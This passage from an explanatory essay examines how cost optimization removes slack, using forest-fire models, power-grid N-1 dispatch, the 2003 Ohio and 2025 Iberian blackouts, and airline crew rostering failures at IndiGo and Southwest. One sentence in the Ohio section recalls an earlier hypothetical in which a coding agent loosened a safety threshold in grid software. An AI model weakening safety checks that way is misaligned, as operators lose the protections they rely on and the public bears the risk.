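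Carlson and Doyle say their model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". The model predicts that failure sizes follow a power law. But a power law is weak evidence that a real system is highly optimized, since other mechanisms also produce power laws. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) reviews several of them. Carlson and Doyle call the power law the least important of their model's features.

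Mark Newman, Michelle Girvan and Doyne Farmer raised a more damaging objection in 2002. The original model minimizes the average loss, so it treats one fire of 300 hectares as no worse than three of 100. They showed that giving extra weight to large losses makes disastrous events much rarer. In the example, minimizing the average of the squared loss gives the 8-and-4 layout. The largest possible fire falls from 300 to 225 hectares, while the average loss rises by only four hectares. The optimizer searches just as hard in both cases, so much of the fragility came from its objective.

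That remedy still relies on the forecast of where fires start. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers often back off from the peak yield, which does mean optimizing less. If the woods are divided evenly, each fire burns 30 more hectares when the forecast is right, but 130 fewer when it is reversed.

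## Power grid dispatch under the N-1 rule

Power grid operators also pay for protection against disturbances. They do it by adding constraints, and then they look for the cheapest plan that satisfies them all. The basic calculation, economic dispatch, divides the demand for electricity among the power stations that are already running. If station $i$ produces $p_i$ megawatts (MW) at a cost of $c_i$ dollars per megawatt-hour, and customers need $D$ megawatts, the problem is

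$$\text{minimize } \sum_i c_ip_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i=D,\quad p_i^{\min}\le p_i\le p_i^{\max},\quad |f_\ell|\le F_\ell .$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the flow on power line $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is the line's rating. US market operators solve a problem like this about every five minutes.

The day before dispatch, grid operators solve a harder problem called unit commitment, in which they decide which stations will run. A large gas or coal station may need hours to start, starting it costs money, and it can't run below a minimum output. Each station therefore needs a yes-or-no decision for every hour, or 2,400 decisions a day for a hundred stations. Like the number of cabinets in the workshop example, these choices can't be fractional, so they require branch and bound.

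US operators used to rely on an approximate method, Lagrangian relaxation, which puts a price on meeting demand and schedules each station separately against that price. The separate schedules rarely added up to exactly what customers needed, so operators adjusted them with rules of thumb. PJM, which runs the grid across all or part of thirteen states, moved its day-ahead market to integer programming in 2004 and estimated the saving at about $60 million a year. In 2011, staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission estimated that the saving across US markets was more than $500 million a year.

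An operator can run both methods on the same day's offers and compare the totals, so this kind of estimate is better than most claims about software. But it measures the cost of the offers, which matches the cost of generation only if the generators don't bid strategically. A larger figure from the Midwest grid operator, $2.1–3.0 billion for 2007 to 2010, covers the benefits of its whole regional market, so only part of it is due to the solver.

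### Paying for a line that might fail

The N-1 rule requires a power system to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. Suppose a city needs 180 MW. A distant station produces electricity for $20 per megawatt-hour and sends it over two identical parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW. A station in the city charges $50 per megawatt-hour. The cheapest plan imports everything, puts 90 MW on each line and costs $3,600 an hour. If one line fails, the other almost instantly has to carry all 180 MW. Its protective equipment then disconnects it, and the city loses power.

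The simplest remedy, called preventive security, is to limit imports to what one line can carry alone. The distant station then supplies 100 MW and the city's station supplies 80 MW. This dispatch costs $6,000 an hour.

A cheaper remedy relies on the time a line takes to heat up. Suppose either line can carry 130 MW for a short period, and the city's station can add 30 MW before that period ends. The operator can then import 130 MW. If one line fails, the other carries 130 MW while the local station raises its output from 50 to 80 MW, which brings the line back to 100 MW. This approach, called corrective security, costs $130\times20+50\times50=\$5{,}100$ an hour.

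| Dispatch | Imports | Local output | Flow on each line | Flow on the survivor just after a failure | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No N-1 rule | 180 MW | 0 | 90 MW | 180 MW | $3,600 |
| Preventive | 100 MW | 80 MW | 50 MW | 100 MW | $6,000 |
| Corrective | 130 MW | 50 MW | 65 MW | 130 MW | $5,100 |

The corrective plan works only if the city's station is already running, so the rule also affects unit commitment. If the station's minimum output were 60 MW, the cheapest secure plan would cost $5,400.

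All three dispatches are hard optima. In the corrective case, the rule adds one constraint, a 130 MW limit on imports, and the solver sets imports at exactly that limit because each extra imported megawatt saves $30 an hour. On a normal day, each line has 35 MW of spare capacity. This slack comes from the explicit constraint and costs the operator $1,500 an hour.

Searching less hard wouldn't reliably provide the same protection. A mild optimizer that accepted any plan within 30% of the lowest cost might import 144 MW for $4,680 an hour. The city would pay $1,080 an hour more than the minimum, and a single failure would still overload the surviving line.

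The secure plan has no slack beyond what the constraint requires. If the surviving line can really carry only 120 MW on a hot, windless afternoon, the corrective dispatch fails.

This slack is worth its cost only if lines fail often enough. Suppose demand stays the same all year, and a blackout would last five hours and cost the city $10,000 per megawatt-hour not supplied, or $9 million in total. If the two lines have two failures a year in total, the preventive dispatch costs $10.5 million for each blackout it avoids and the corrective dispatch costs $6.6 million, so only the corrective dispatch costs less than the blackouts it avoids.

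The N-1 rule skips this calculation. It treats a line that fails every month the same as one that fails every forty years, which is crude, but nobody has to guess the probability of a rare disaster to apply it. Customers bear most of the losses from a blackout, so a grid company that set its own margin would probably choose one that is too small, which is a good reason for a law to set the minimum.

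### One constraint for every outage

In a real network, the power from a failed line spreads over many others. Suppose three lines run side by side and the third has twice the reactance (opposition to alternating current) of each of the others. Power divides in inverse proportion to reactance, so a transfer of 200 MW splits into 80, 80 and 40 MW. If the first line fails, the second picks up two-thirds of its flow and the third picks up one-third, so they carry about 133 and 67 MW.

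Engineers call these shares line outage distribution factors. If $L_{\ell k}$ is the share of line $k$'s flow that moves to line $\ell$ when $k$ fails, and $E_\ell$ is the emergency rating of line $\ell$, the N-1 rule for line failures becomes

$$|f_\ell+L_{\ell k}f_k|\le E_\ell\quad\text{for every line }\ell\text{ and every failure }k.$$

In the simplified model that most dispatch software uses, the factors depend only on the network, not on how much power is flowing, so the operator can calculate them in advance and the problem remains a linear programme. For the city's two lines, the factor is 1.

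The N-1 rule creates a very large number of constraints. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes a model of the eastern North American grid with 57,600 lines. Checking every line against the loss of every other would take about 3.3 billion comparisons. Dispatch software therefore usually starts with few of these constraints, finds the cheapest plan, tests it against a list of credible failures and adds only the constraints that the plan breaks. It repeats this until the plan passes every test.

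### The rule in law

In 2003 the North American rule was a policy written by NERC, an industry body that could not enforce it. The policy required operators to ensure that instability, uncontrolled separation and cascading outages "will not occur as a result of the most severe single contingency". After a failure, they had 30 minutes to make the system ready for the next one. The Task Force's first recommendation was to make compliance mandatory, with substantial penalties. Congress passed the necessary law in 2005, and NERC's standards became enforceable in 2007. They now require operators to keep the system within limits before and after credible failures. A separate planning standard also covers some double failures, such as the loss of two circuits on the same towers, though it often allows planners to meet the requirement by cutting off customers.

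In the European Union, the rule is part of Commission Regulation 2017/1485, which requires the equipment still in service after a listed failure to cope with the new situation without breaking security limits. Operators sort failures into three classes: ordinary (a single element), exceptional (several elements with a common cause), and out-of-range (several elements with no common cause). They must secure the grid against ordinary failures and against exceptional ones that are likely or damaging enough, but need not secure it against out-of-range ones. The regulation also suspends the rule while an operator prepares and carries out remedies, so the grid can legally be unprotected against a second failure during that time.

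### What a grid can pass and still fail

A grid with 1,000 components has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and 166 million possible triples, which is why the law starts with single failures. Suppose each component fails once in ten years. If failures are independent, one will follow another within 30 minutes about once every 21 months. Most of those pairs will be too far apart on the grid to matter. But a storm, a shared tower or the same wrong setting in many machines makes failures within minutes of each other much more likely than if they were independent.

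Grid failures that appear manageable can still follow one another too quickly to control. On 4 July 2025, a broken wire disconnected a 400-kilovolt line in the Czech Republic. According to *4 July 2025 Grid Incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, generation in one part of the system fell unexpectedly a couple of minutes later, and other lines became increasingly overloaded.

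The simplified flow model is a further gap. If resistance is ignored, the power that a line carries from $i$ to $j$ is

$$f=\frac{V_iV_j}{x}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j)\;\approx\;\frac{\theta_i-\theta_j}{x},$$

where $V$ is the voltage at each end as a fraction of normal, $x$ is the reactance and $\theta$ measures how far each end is ahead or behind in the alternating cycle. The approximation on the right assumes normal voltages and small angles. At an angle of 30 degrees it overstates the flow by about 5%. If the voltage at both ends has dropped to 93% as well, it overstates the flow by 21%.

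The larger problem is that the approximation can't represent the maximum power a line can deliver, which applies whatever the line's temperature. The exact expression has this maximum, but the straight-line version rises forever. The approximation also omits reactive power, which flows back and forth to maintain the electric and magnetic fields in equipment. Reactive power does no useful work, but too little of it lets the voltage fall and too much pushes the voltage up. It doesn't travel far, so operators have to manage it locally. The Task Force estimated that on the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, the lines and transformers around Cleveland and Akron consumed slightly more reactive power than the customers did. The lines' consumption grows with the square of the current, so carrying 10% more current takes 21% more reactive power.

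Operators know this and usually check the solver's plan against a full model. If the plan would let the voltage drop too far, they can lower a flow limit in the dispatch problem until the voltage stays acceptable. The solver then treats this substitute limit as exact and schedules flow right up to it, even though the flow that keeps the voltage acceptable changes with the weather and with which stations are running.

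The full model generally compares one settled state with another. It doesn't show whether the grid will swing wildly in the seconds between them, or whether protective equipment will disconnect a power station during a brief spike. Engineers study these effects with separate simulations, which are too slow to run for every plan the solver evaluates.

### Whether operation drifts back towards the limit

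Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras, David Newman and colleagues argued in 2007 that the margins engineers add to a power grid tend to disappear. Demand grows and companies want to make full use of their existing lines, so spare capacity shrinks until there is a blackout. Engineers then strengthen the parts that failed, which restores some margin, and the same pressures use it up again. In the researchers' simulations, the grid settled near a critical point where blackouts of every size occurred.

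Near such a point, the frequency of blackouts follows a power law. If the chance of exceeding a given size is inversely proportional to that size, blackouts ten times larger are only ten times rarer, so the largest ones account for much of the total harm. Carreras, Newman, Dobson and a colleague had earlier found a power-law tail in fifteen years of North American records. As with the forest fires, the tail is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. The argument about incentives is more convincing because each step is familiar from ordinary grid management.

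The city's two lines show how the drift can happen without anyone breaking the rule. When the operator learns that a line can briefly carry 130 MW, it can keep the existing dispatch with a larger safety margin or import 30 MW more. Importing more saves $900 an hour, so an exact solver will choose it as soon as someone enters the new rating. Both dispatches satisfy N-1, but if a line fails, only the one with more imports depends on the local station responding on time.

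An enforced N-1 rule stops this drift at the minimum margin it requires, but doesn't protect any margin above that, including whatever would have helped the grid survive a second failure. Dobson and colleagues also warned that some ways of preventing small blackouts could eventually make large ones more likely, since the owners of a grid that rarely fails have little reason to strengthen it.

### Ohio, August 2003

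On 14 August 2003 a blackout that began in Ohio left about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario without power, some of them for four days. Estimates of the cost in the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

At 15:05, shortly before the blackout, the grid met the N-1 criterion. Investigators matched a computer model to measurements from more than 1,500 places and used it to simulate over 800 possible failures at that time. None would have pushed a line or a voltage past its limit. The Task Force concluded that no electrical condition before 15:05 directly caused the blackout.

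Just after 15:05 a major line touched a tree and disconnected. The grid kept running, but two of the simulated failures would now have overloaded other lines, so the operators had to adjust the grid within 30 minutes. They didn't know this. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, the utility that ran this part of the grid, had stalled at about 14:14, and nothing had alerted the control room to the stall. The organization that oversaw reliability in the region was using outdated data and couldn't detect the breach either.

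A second line hit a tree 26 minutes after the first, and a third followed less than ten minutes later. None of the three was carrying more than its emergency rating. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to all of them, so one cause produced what the N-1 rule would count as three failures. Smaller lines then overloaded and failed. If the operators had cut off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron by about 15:46, they might have stopped the collapse. At 16:06 one more major line disconnected, and the failure spread across the region within minutes.

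NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) traces the causes to decisions and failures to act by people and organizations, not just to the tree or the alarm processor. That is fair, and it means the N-1 calculation depended on work done outside it. An operator can't restore a security margin without knowing which lines are in service, and a line can fail while loaded below its rating if a tree is too close to it.

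The limits themselves were also too loose. FirstEnergy accepted voltages as low as 90% of normal, while most of its neighbours required at least 95% in normal operation. Its predecessor had also used 95%, but FirstEnergy dropped the tighter limits around 1998. In this case people loosened a safety threshold, as the coding agent did in the earlier hypothetical about grid software.

In simulations, if the Perry nuclear plant had shut down before the first line failed, an extra 150 MW of demand, about 2% of the local total, could have caused a voltage collapse. Another utility, American Electric Power, had studied the area earlier that year and found nine pairs of failures that would probably cause a collapse across north-east Ohio when large amounts of power were flowing north. It shared the results with FirstEnergy in May. FirstEnergy's own summer study mostly didn't look beyond single failures.

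Electricity trading sends power over long distances from cheap stations to expensive areas. The Task Force found that these flows neither caused nor contributed to the blackout, though many people had blamed them. Records of the actual trades showed that power passing through on its way between other companies made up only 10% of the load on the Cleveland-Akron lines. Shortly before the final major line failed, cancelling every such trade would have reduced that line's load by 4%. The flows did affect where the failure spread once the cascade had begun.

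Least-cost dispatch therefore didn't start this blackout. The Task Force left open whether competition had made the grid more fragile over the years, and recommended an independent study of competition and reliability. Between 1986 and 2002, peak demand in the United States grew by 26% while transmission capacity grew little. This history fits the idea that spare capacity shrinks over time, but it concerns investment by companies and regulators. Dispatch programs don't control that investment or tree trimming.

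### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* says the blackout affected more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the official European investigation, calls it the first blackout on the European system caused by excessive voltage.

At 12:03, power and voltage across the peninsula started to swing back and forth. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, traced the first swings to a malfunctioning solar plant. It calmed them by connecting more lines and cutting exports, and did so again after a second episode at 12:19. These measures also left power lines lightly loaded, and lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Red Eléctrica's *Incidente en el Sistema Eléctrico Peninsular Español el 28 de abril* (2025) reports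 that the operator also asked for another gas-fired station in the south to help control the voltage, but the quickest one available needed an hour and a half to start up.

At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 MW of generation with it. That generation had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further. Nineteen seconds later another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, followed within a second or so by 928 MW across five provinces. Each loss raised the voltage and caused more generators to disconnect. Automatic systems cut off customers to balance supply and demand. This is the right response to a shortage of power, but it couldn't stop this failure because reducing demand tends to raise the voltage. By 12:33:30 at the latest, the whole mainland was without power.

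The evidence that the system met N-1 before the 2025 blackout is good but less direct than the evidence for 2003. Red Eléctrica (2026) states that, according to the European report, every analysis showed the system meeting all its security criteria. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but other accounts support it. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) reports that the regional coordination centre had found no N-1 violations at the planning stage. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* adds that voltages on the 400-kilovolt network had stayed below Spain's limit of 435 kilovolts.

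Those analyses assumed that every power station would meet its legal obligations, and Red Eléctrica (2025) explains that its security checks always assume this. On the day, however, several conventional stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Many generators also had protective settings that didn't match the rules or the needs of the grid, and the first large ones disconnected while the transmission network's voltage was still within limits. Spain's upper voltage limit was close to the level at which generators disconnect, so a plan could stay within the limit and still leave almost no room for a surge. Portugal's limit was lower, at 420 kilovolts.

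Red Eléctrica argues that the N-1 rule could not have covered these events, because it counts at least nine incorrect disconnections, or "at least N-9". This is a reasonable count of the equipment that failed, but it misleadingly suggests that the failures were independent. If the first disconnection raised the voltage and the higher voltage caused the next one, the later failures were consequences of the first. The North American wording of the rule expressly forbids a single failure from causing a cascade. On that reading, the real grid was not N-1 secure at 12:32, even though its model was. Gaps in the data make the exact chain uncertain. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the investigators as saying that some owners had no fault recordings and that many events came too close together to put in order.

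Cost optimization probably played an indirect part in Spain. When Red Eléctrica cut exports by more than 1,800 MW, generators had to reduce their output. Under the market rules, price determined which ones did, as if the whole country were a single point on the grid. Red Eléctrica says the cheapest reductions came mainly from solar plants in the south. These reductions emptied the long lines that carry southern power towards France and removed reactive absorption, neither of which the price reflected. Reactive absorption fell because these plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to the electricity they generate. This explanation suits Red Eléctrica because it attributes the problem to the market rules rather than the company's own decisions, but it agrees with the mechanisms in the European investigation.

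The schedule for the day is more controversial. In Spain, power stations first offer their output to the market, and Red Eléctrica then checks whether the resulting schedule is secure and adds conventional stations if it needs them for voltage control. The US research institute EPRI notes that one generator became unavailable the night before and was not replaced, and that the schedule had the lowest number of voltage-controlling stations of 2025. Giorgi (2025), in *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*, reports that the government's inquiry found planning failures and too little capacity to control voltage. Red Eléctrica replies that the European panel didn't list the schedule among the causes. It also cites simulations by panel members from outside the company, in which the stations already running would have prevented the blackout by absorbing more reactive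 power.

Both sides could be right. The scheduled stations may have been enough if all of them had performed as required, but too few to allow for some falling short. A least-cost schedule would tend to produce that result, because minimizing cost gives no reason to include more voltage-controlling stations than the operator's minimum. The stations' owners also had little reason to do better, since ENTSO-E found that they faced no economic consequence for missing the reactive-power requirement.

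The plan came from ranking offers by price, which is among the simplest forms of optimization, rather than from a powerful search. Choosing at random among the cheaper offers would probably have shut down much of the same southern solar output. A constraint on where the reductions could fall, or on how much reactive absorption they could remove, would have dealt with the problem directly, as would better use of the equipment. According to EPRI (2025), Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be able to control voltage but had never used the capability, and its grid operator planned to start in the last quarter of 2025.

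## Airline crew rosters without spare capacity

Airline crew rostering has no equivalent of the N-1 rule. Duty-time law limits how long pilots can work but doesn't require airlines to keep a minimum number of spare pilots. A solver that minimizes cost will schedule only as many spares as its constraints require.

### How airlines build a roster

Airlines usually plan crews in two stages. In crew pairing, the planner groups flights into trips, called pairings, that start and end at a crew's home base. In rostering, the planner assigns the pairings to individual crew members, working around their leave and training.

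Parmentier and Meunier (2017), in *Aircraft routing and crew pairing*, treat Air France's pairing problem as set partitioning, which means dividing a set into groups so that every member belongs to exactly one. Let $c_p$ be the cost of pairing $p$, and let $y_p$ be 1 if the airline uses that pairing and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is then

$$\text{minimize }\sum_p c_p\,y_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{p\text{ containing }\ell}y_p=1\ \text{ for every flight }\ell .$$

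Most of the legal limits, such as rest rules, don't appear in this formula because the solver considers only pairings that satisfy them. At Air France, a pairing can last at most four days, and the collective agreements run to hundreds of pages. Separate constraints cap the share of pairings longer than three days and the share of working days with more than three flights.

Several thousand flights allow far too many pairings to list, so the solver uses column generation. It starts with a small set of pairings and finds the cheapest way to cover every flight, temporarily allowing fractions of a pairing. This gives each flight a price, which is roughly what covering it adds to the total cost. The solver then looks for a new pairing that costs less than the sum of its flights' prices, adds it to the set, and recalculates. When no such pairing exists, the fractional solution can't be improved.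 A final step adds the few pairings that could still be part of the best solution once fractions are no longer allowed. Parmentier and Meunier's program solved Air France's largest pairing problems to proven optimality within minutes.

Rostering can take the same form, where each option is a complete month of work for one person. The solver picks one option per person so that every pairing has its crew.

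The cost $c_p$ in the Air France model consists of wages and hotel nights, with no term for delay. Suppose one crew can fly four morning flights for €900, with the minimum allowed break of 30 minutes between the second and third. Two crews could split the flights for €600 each. The solver assigns one crew, which saves €300. If the second flight lands 20 minutes late, the third leaves 20 minutes late, whereas a separate crew would have been ready.

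Aircraft schedules lose slack for a similar reason. Airlines want to get the most use out of their most fuel-efficient aircraft, which leads to short turnarounds between flights (Baty and Parmentier, 2026, *Managing delay in tail assignment*).

### How one late flight delays others

An aircraft that arrives late can make up time on the ground only if its turnaround is longer than necessary. *Integrating Delay-Absorption Capability into Flight Departure Delay Prediction* (2025) describes the rule: any delay beyond this buffer passes to the next flight. If an aircraft starts $d$ minutes late and each turnaround has $s$ minutes of slack, then after $k$ turnarounds it is still late by

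$$\max(d-ks,\,0),$$

so the delay lasts about $d/s$ turnarounds. The total delay across all the flights is about $d^2/2s$ plus half the original delay, which means that a delay twice as long does nearly four times the damage.

One delay can also cause several more. Delays spread through aircraft, crews and connecting passengers, according to the review *Operational Research* (2023). If the crew of a late aircraft is due to fly a different one next, both aircraft may leave late. The effect of slack for an initial delay of 60 minutes is as follows.

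| Slack per turnaround | Turnarounds until on time | Total delay for one aircraft | Late flights if each late arrival holds up two departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12 | 390 minutes | 4,095 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 210 minutes | 63 |
| 20 minutes | 3 | 120 minutes | 7 |

The last column is an upper limit, because the branches would meet and most short-haul aircraft stop flying at night. An aircraft that makes six flights a day with 5 minutes of slack would finish the day 35 minutes late and start the next morning on time. But the column still shows why a few minutes of slack matter much more in a connected network than along a single route.

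Duty limits can turn a short delay into a cancellation. If the law allows 10 hours on duty and the roster uses 9 hours 50 minutes, a 15-minute delay leaves the last flight without a legal crew, unless the rules permit an extension or a reserve crew can take over.

### Reserves and shared causes

Airlines keep reserve crews for roughly the same reason shops keep spare stock. Suppose an airline has 1,000 duties a day, and each crew has an independent 1% chance of being absent. On average ten crews are missing, and 16 reserves are enough on about 97% of days. An airline with 10,000 duties would need only about 119 reserves for the same protection, because independent absences average out. A large airline therefore seems able to keep fewer reserves relative to its size, in this case 1.2% of duties instead of 1.6%.

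Suppose a new rest rule removes 5% of the crews. The smaller airline then has 50 gaps on top of its usual absences and only 16 reserves, so more than 40 duties go uncovered every day. If absences were independent, 50 or more would occur there on fewer than one day in $10^{18}$. The larger airline has 500 gaps and only 119 reserves. Its more efficient plan keeps fewer reserves per crew, so a larger share of its duties goes uncovered.

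The airline couldn't sensibly employ 5% more crews just in case the law changes. But a rule change, unlike a storm, takes effect on a known date, so the planner can enter the new limits in the model months early. The solver will then either produce a legal roster or prove that none exists for that many flights and crews.

### Putting a price on delay

The simplest way to add slack is to lengthen every minimum turnaround. Air France has done this for its aircraft, but Baty and Parmentier report that the longer minimums often leave no feasible plan. Longer minimums also add slack where it isn't needed.

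Baty and Parmentier instead add the expected cost of delay to the objective. Their program takes a set of possible delays, calculates how each would spread along a proposed route, and averages the cost. Longer delays cost more per minute because passengers miss connections and crews work overtime. In the four-flight morning example, suppose the second flight runs late one day in five and each late day costs €2,000. Using one crew then adds an expected €400 in delay costs but saves only €300, so the solver chooses two crews.

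On Air France schedules of up to 600 flights, their method took a few hours to find plans that were on average within 0.28% of the optimum. They report a better balance between operating cost and delay than they got from longer minimum turnarounds. The method still optimizes hard, but the score it optimizes gives slack a value. That value depends on which delays are in the set, and delays drawn from ordinary operations won't justify reserves for a change in the law.

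According to *Benders Decomposition for Robust Tactical Railway Crew Scheduling* (2024), Shebalov and Klabjan built pairings in 2006 that maximize the number of "move-up" crews, who can swap tasks with other crews on the day. This gives the airline more ways to cover for a late crew without adding idle time to every connection.

Planned slack can greatly reduce delays in hospital surgery schedules, where, as in airline rosters, delays pass from one job to the next. In a case study, *A Robust Chance Constrained Approach to Surgery Scheduling* (2026) compared a schedule that allows for uncertainty with one that ignores it. Allowing for uncertainty cut the number of operations delayed by more than 90 minutes from 3.0 to 0.1 per schedule. It also cut total overtime by 42%, because the slack absorbed overruns. The gain might be smaller for an airline, whose planners already allow some time for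 delay and whose aircraft and crews can be stranded in the wrong city.

### IndiGo, December 2025

In January 2024 India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), announced stricter duty rules after studying pilots' rosters and fatigue reports. Its release, reprinted as Aviation & Defence Universe's *Airline operators to comply with revised regulations by 1st June 2024* (2024), lists the main changes:

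- Weekly rest rose from 36 hours to 48.
- The legal night, which had ended at 5 a.m., now ended at 6 a.m.
- A duty that ran into the night could include at most eight hours of flying and ten hours on duty.
- The maximum number of landings in night operations fell from six to two.

Fatigue affects pilots and passengers, but a roster's cost doesn't include it, so the law adds it as a constraint. This constraint can be expensive. Twelve night landings need at least two crews if each crew is limited to six, but at least six crews if the limit is two.

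Airlines had plenty of notice. The first deadline was June 2024, but the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Pilot Duty Norms* (2024) confirmed that airlines could stay on the 2019 rules until the regulator approved their new schemes. Aviation minister Naidu told parliament in *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo* (2025) that the rules took effect in two phases, on 1 July and 1 November 2025. IndiGo, which carries more than 60% of India's domestic passengers, had assured the government that it would comply fully and could operate its winter schedule. The July phase brought in the longer weekly rest, and the November phase added the stricter night limits. The July phase caused relatively little trouble, according to Outlook Business' *IndiGo Flight Cancellations & DGCA's FDTL Rules*.

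From 3 to 5 December, IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, stranding more than 300,000 passengers. It operated only 706 flights on 5 December. Cancellations continued, and DT Next's *Domestic airlines cancelled 6,890 flights affecting over 9.66 lakh passengers in Dec* puts IndiGo's total for the month at 5,689, although bad weather also led all airlines to cancel flights.

The Week's *What were the flight duty rules that caused IndiGo to cancel hundreds* (2025) reported that IndiGo publicly blamed the new rules, weather, congestion and technical glitches. But IndiGo acknowledged to the regulator that the main causes were misjudgment and gaps in its planning for the rules' second phase, according to Connected to India.

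A four-member DGCA committee investigated. Patel (2025), in *DGCA committee submits report on IndiGo flight disruption in early December*, describes its report as confidential, so the main public evidence is the regulator's January 2026 statement. The Pioneer's *IndiGo fined INR 22.2 cr for December chaos* (2026) lists the primary causes given in that statement: "over-optimisation of operations", inadequate preparation for the new rules, weak software systems and poor management oversight. IndiGo had designed rosters to maximize duty periods and left minimal margins for recovery. It relied increasingly on flying crews as passengers to their next job and swapping aircraft between flights. Scroll's *DGCA fines IndiGo Rs 22.2 crore for December flight disruptions* quotes the finding that a focus on maximizing the use of crew, aircraft and network "significantly reduced roster buffer margins".

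"Over-optimisation" here means that the airline left too little slack. The public statement doesn't mention a solver searching too hard or finding an unusual roster that exploited an error. As with grid dispatch, a less thorough search for the same objective wouldn't reliably have added the missing reserves.

The number of pilots also appears to have been only part of the problem. Oneindia's *Why IndiGo Was Hit Hardest by New Flight Norms* reports that the airline calculated it needed 2,422 captains and had 2,357, a shortfall of 65, or 2.7%. According to ASL India, an internal ministry review counted 4,575 pilots of all ranks for 307 aircraft. The usual benchmark of six two-pilot crews per aircraft requires 3,684, which would leave a surplus of 891, although this rule of thumb may not reflect the new limits. Both figures could be correct, because an airline can have enough pilots overall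 but too few captains who can legally fly at night from the right city. When the roster has little margin, a 2.7% shortfall can still ground many more than 2.7% of flights, because each missing captain also strands an aircraft and the rest of its crew.

Other Indian airlines faced the same rules and had fewer problems. On 2 December, when the cancellations first escalated, 35% of IndiGo's flights were on time, compared with 67% at Air India and 73% at Akasa. Oneindia attributes the difference to the rivals' smaller networks and less frequent flights. That may be partly right, but IndiGo's shortage of spare crew probably mattered too. Optimization software is a less likely explanation, since large airlines commonly use it. It is also unclear from the public statement whether IndiGo's software had the wrong rules or crew numbers, or whether managers sold more flights than a correct model could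 have staffed.

The DGCA fined IndiGo 222 million rupees (about $2.5 million), or about 89,000 rupees for each flight cancelled from 3 to 5 December. Most of the fine was for 68 days of continued failure to comply with the duty rules. By the time of Naidu's statement, IndiGo had refunded more than 7.5 billion rupees, over thirty times the fine, so the cancellations gave it a much stronger reason than the fine did to keep more crew in reserve. The regulator also ordered a 500-million-rupee bank guarantee, which it will release in stages as it certifies reforms, and told the airline to remove the head of its operations control centre from that role.

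Other measures dealt with slack directly. The government told IndiGo to add reserve crews, and the regulator cut the airline's winter schedule by 10%, according to Devdiscourse's *Massive Flight Cancellations Disrupt Thousands in December*. Flying fewer flights with the same crews immediately creates spare capacity. The Pioneer's *Aviation regulator DGCA enhances monitoring of airlines to ensure compliance with norms* reports that the regulator now also monitors whether airlines' buffers are adequate. This monitoring brings Indian crew planning closer to the N-1 rule, although checking a buffer is weaker than setting a legal minimum.

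### Southwest, December 2022

A planning solver works days or weeks ahead with settled data. When the schedule breaks down on the day, the airline has to solve a recovery problem by finding new crews and aircraft. *Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search* (2025) explains that airlines usually split this into separate aircraft, crew and passenger problems, that each is hard to solve, and that new disruptions keep arriving in the meantime.

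The US carrier Southwest failed to recover promptly from a winter storm. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2023-12-11* (2023), Southwest cancelled or significantly delayed more than 16,900 flights between 21 December 2022 and 2 January 2023, affecting over two million passengers. Other airlines recovered from the same storm relatively quickly (Louisville Public Media, 2023).

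Watterson (2023), Southwest's chief operating officer, described the sequence to the US Senate in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*. The storm closed most of the airline's operation in Denver and at Chicago Midway, where a quarter of its flight crews were based. Crews generally worked three-day sequences of flights, so when a crew couldn't leave on the first day, its later flights had no crew either. By 24 December, the problem had changed from weather to crew scheduling.

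Watterson said the crew software kept running, but schedulers couldn't record changes fast enough. If they can process 100 changes an hour and 150 arrive, then after ten hours 500 changes are missing from the system, and the solver is assigning crews based on where they used to be. A better search wouldn't help, because the error is in the data. On 26 December Southwest decided to cancel two-thirds of its flights for the next three days. If cancellations cut the changes in the example to 50 an hour, the backlog would clear in ten hours. Southwest returned to a full schedule on 30 December with few problems.

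Murray (2023), who led the Southwest pilots' union and so was an interested witness, told the same hearing that separate programs planned aircraft and crews. The aircraft program took little account of where crews were, so its plans could need pilots who were somewhere else. Other airlines had used the same crew solver through the storm without trouble. Between 1,000 and 2,500 Southwest pilots a day were travelling as passengers, which suggests the airline had pilots but couldn't match them to aircraft. Murray blamed years of underinvestment and cited a similar breakdown in October 2021 that led to more than 2,200 cancelled flights.

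Watterson conceded that "we did not have enough winter operational resilience", but defended the airline's published schedule and staffing. The Department of Transportation closed its investigation into unrealistic scheduling without deciding whether the schedule had been unrealistic. The department's $140 million penalty was for failures in telephone support, flight notifications and refunds, and Southwest denied breaking the law. There is therefore no official finding that an over-optimized schedule caused the collapse. The testimony better supports the explanation that there was too little optimization during recovery, since the airline lacked a program that could work through a large backlog of broken pairings and match crews to aircraft.

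Southwest later invested $112.4 million in its control centre, including new optimizers for aircraft and crew recovery. For this, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) credited it with $11 million of the penalty. Among the ten largest US airlines, Southwest rose from sixth in punctuality and eighth in completed flights in 2022 to third in both for the first nine months of 2025. The department attributes this to the airline's operational investments, particularly the control centre. But Southwest spent more than $1 billion on its operations in that period, and the 2022 rankings include most of the December collapse, so the share of the improvement due to the new optimizers is unclear.

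## Supply chains run with little stock

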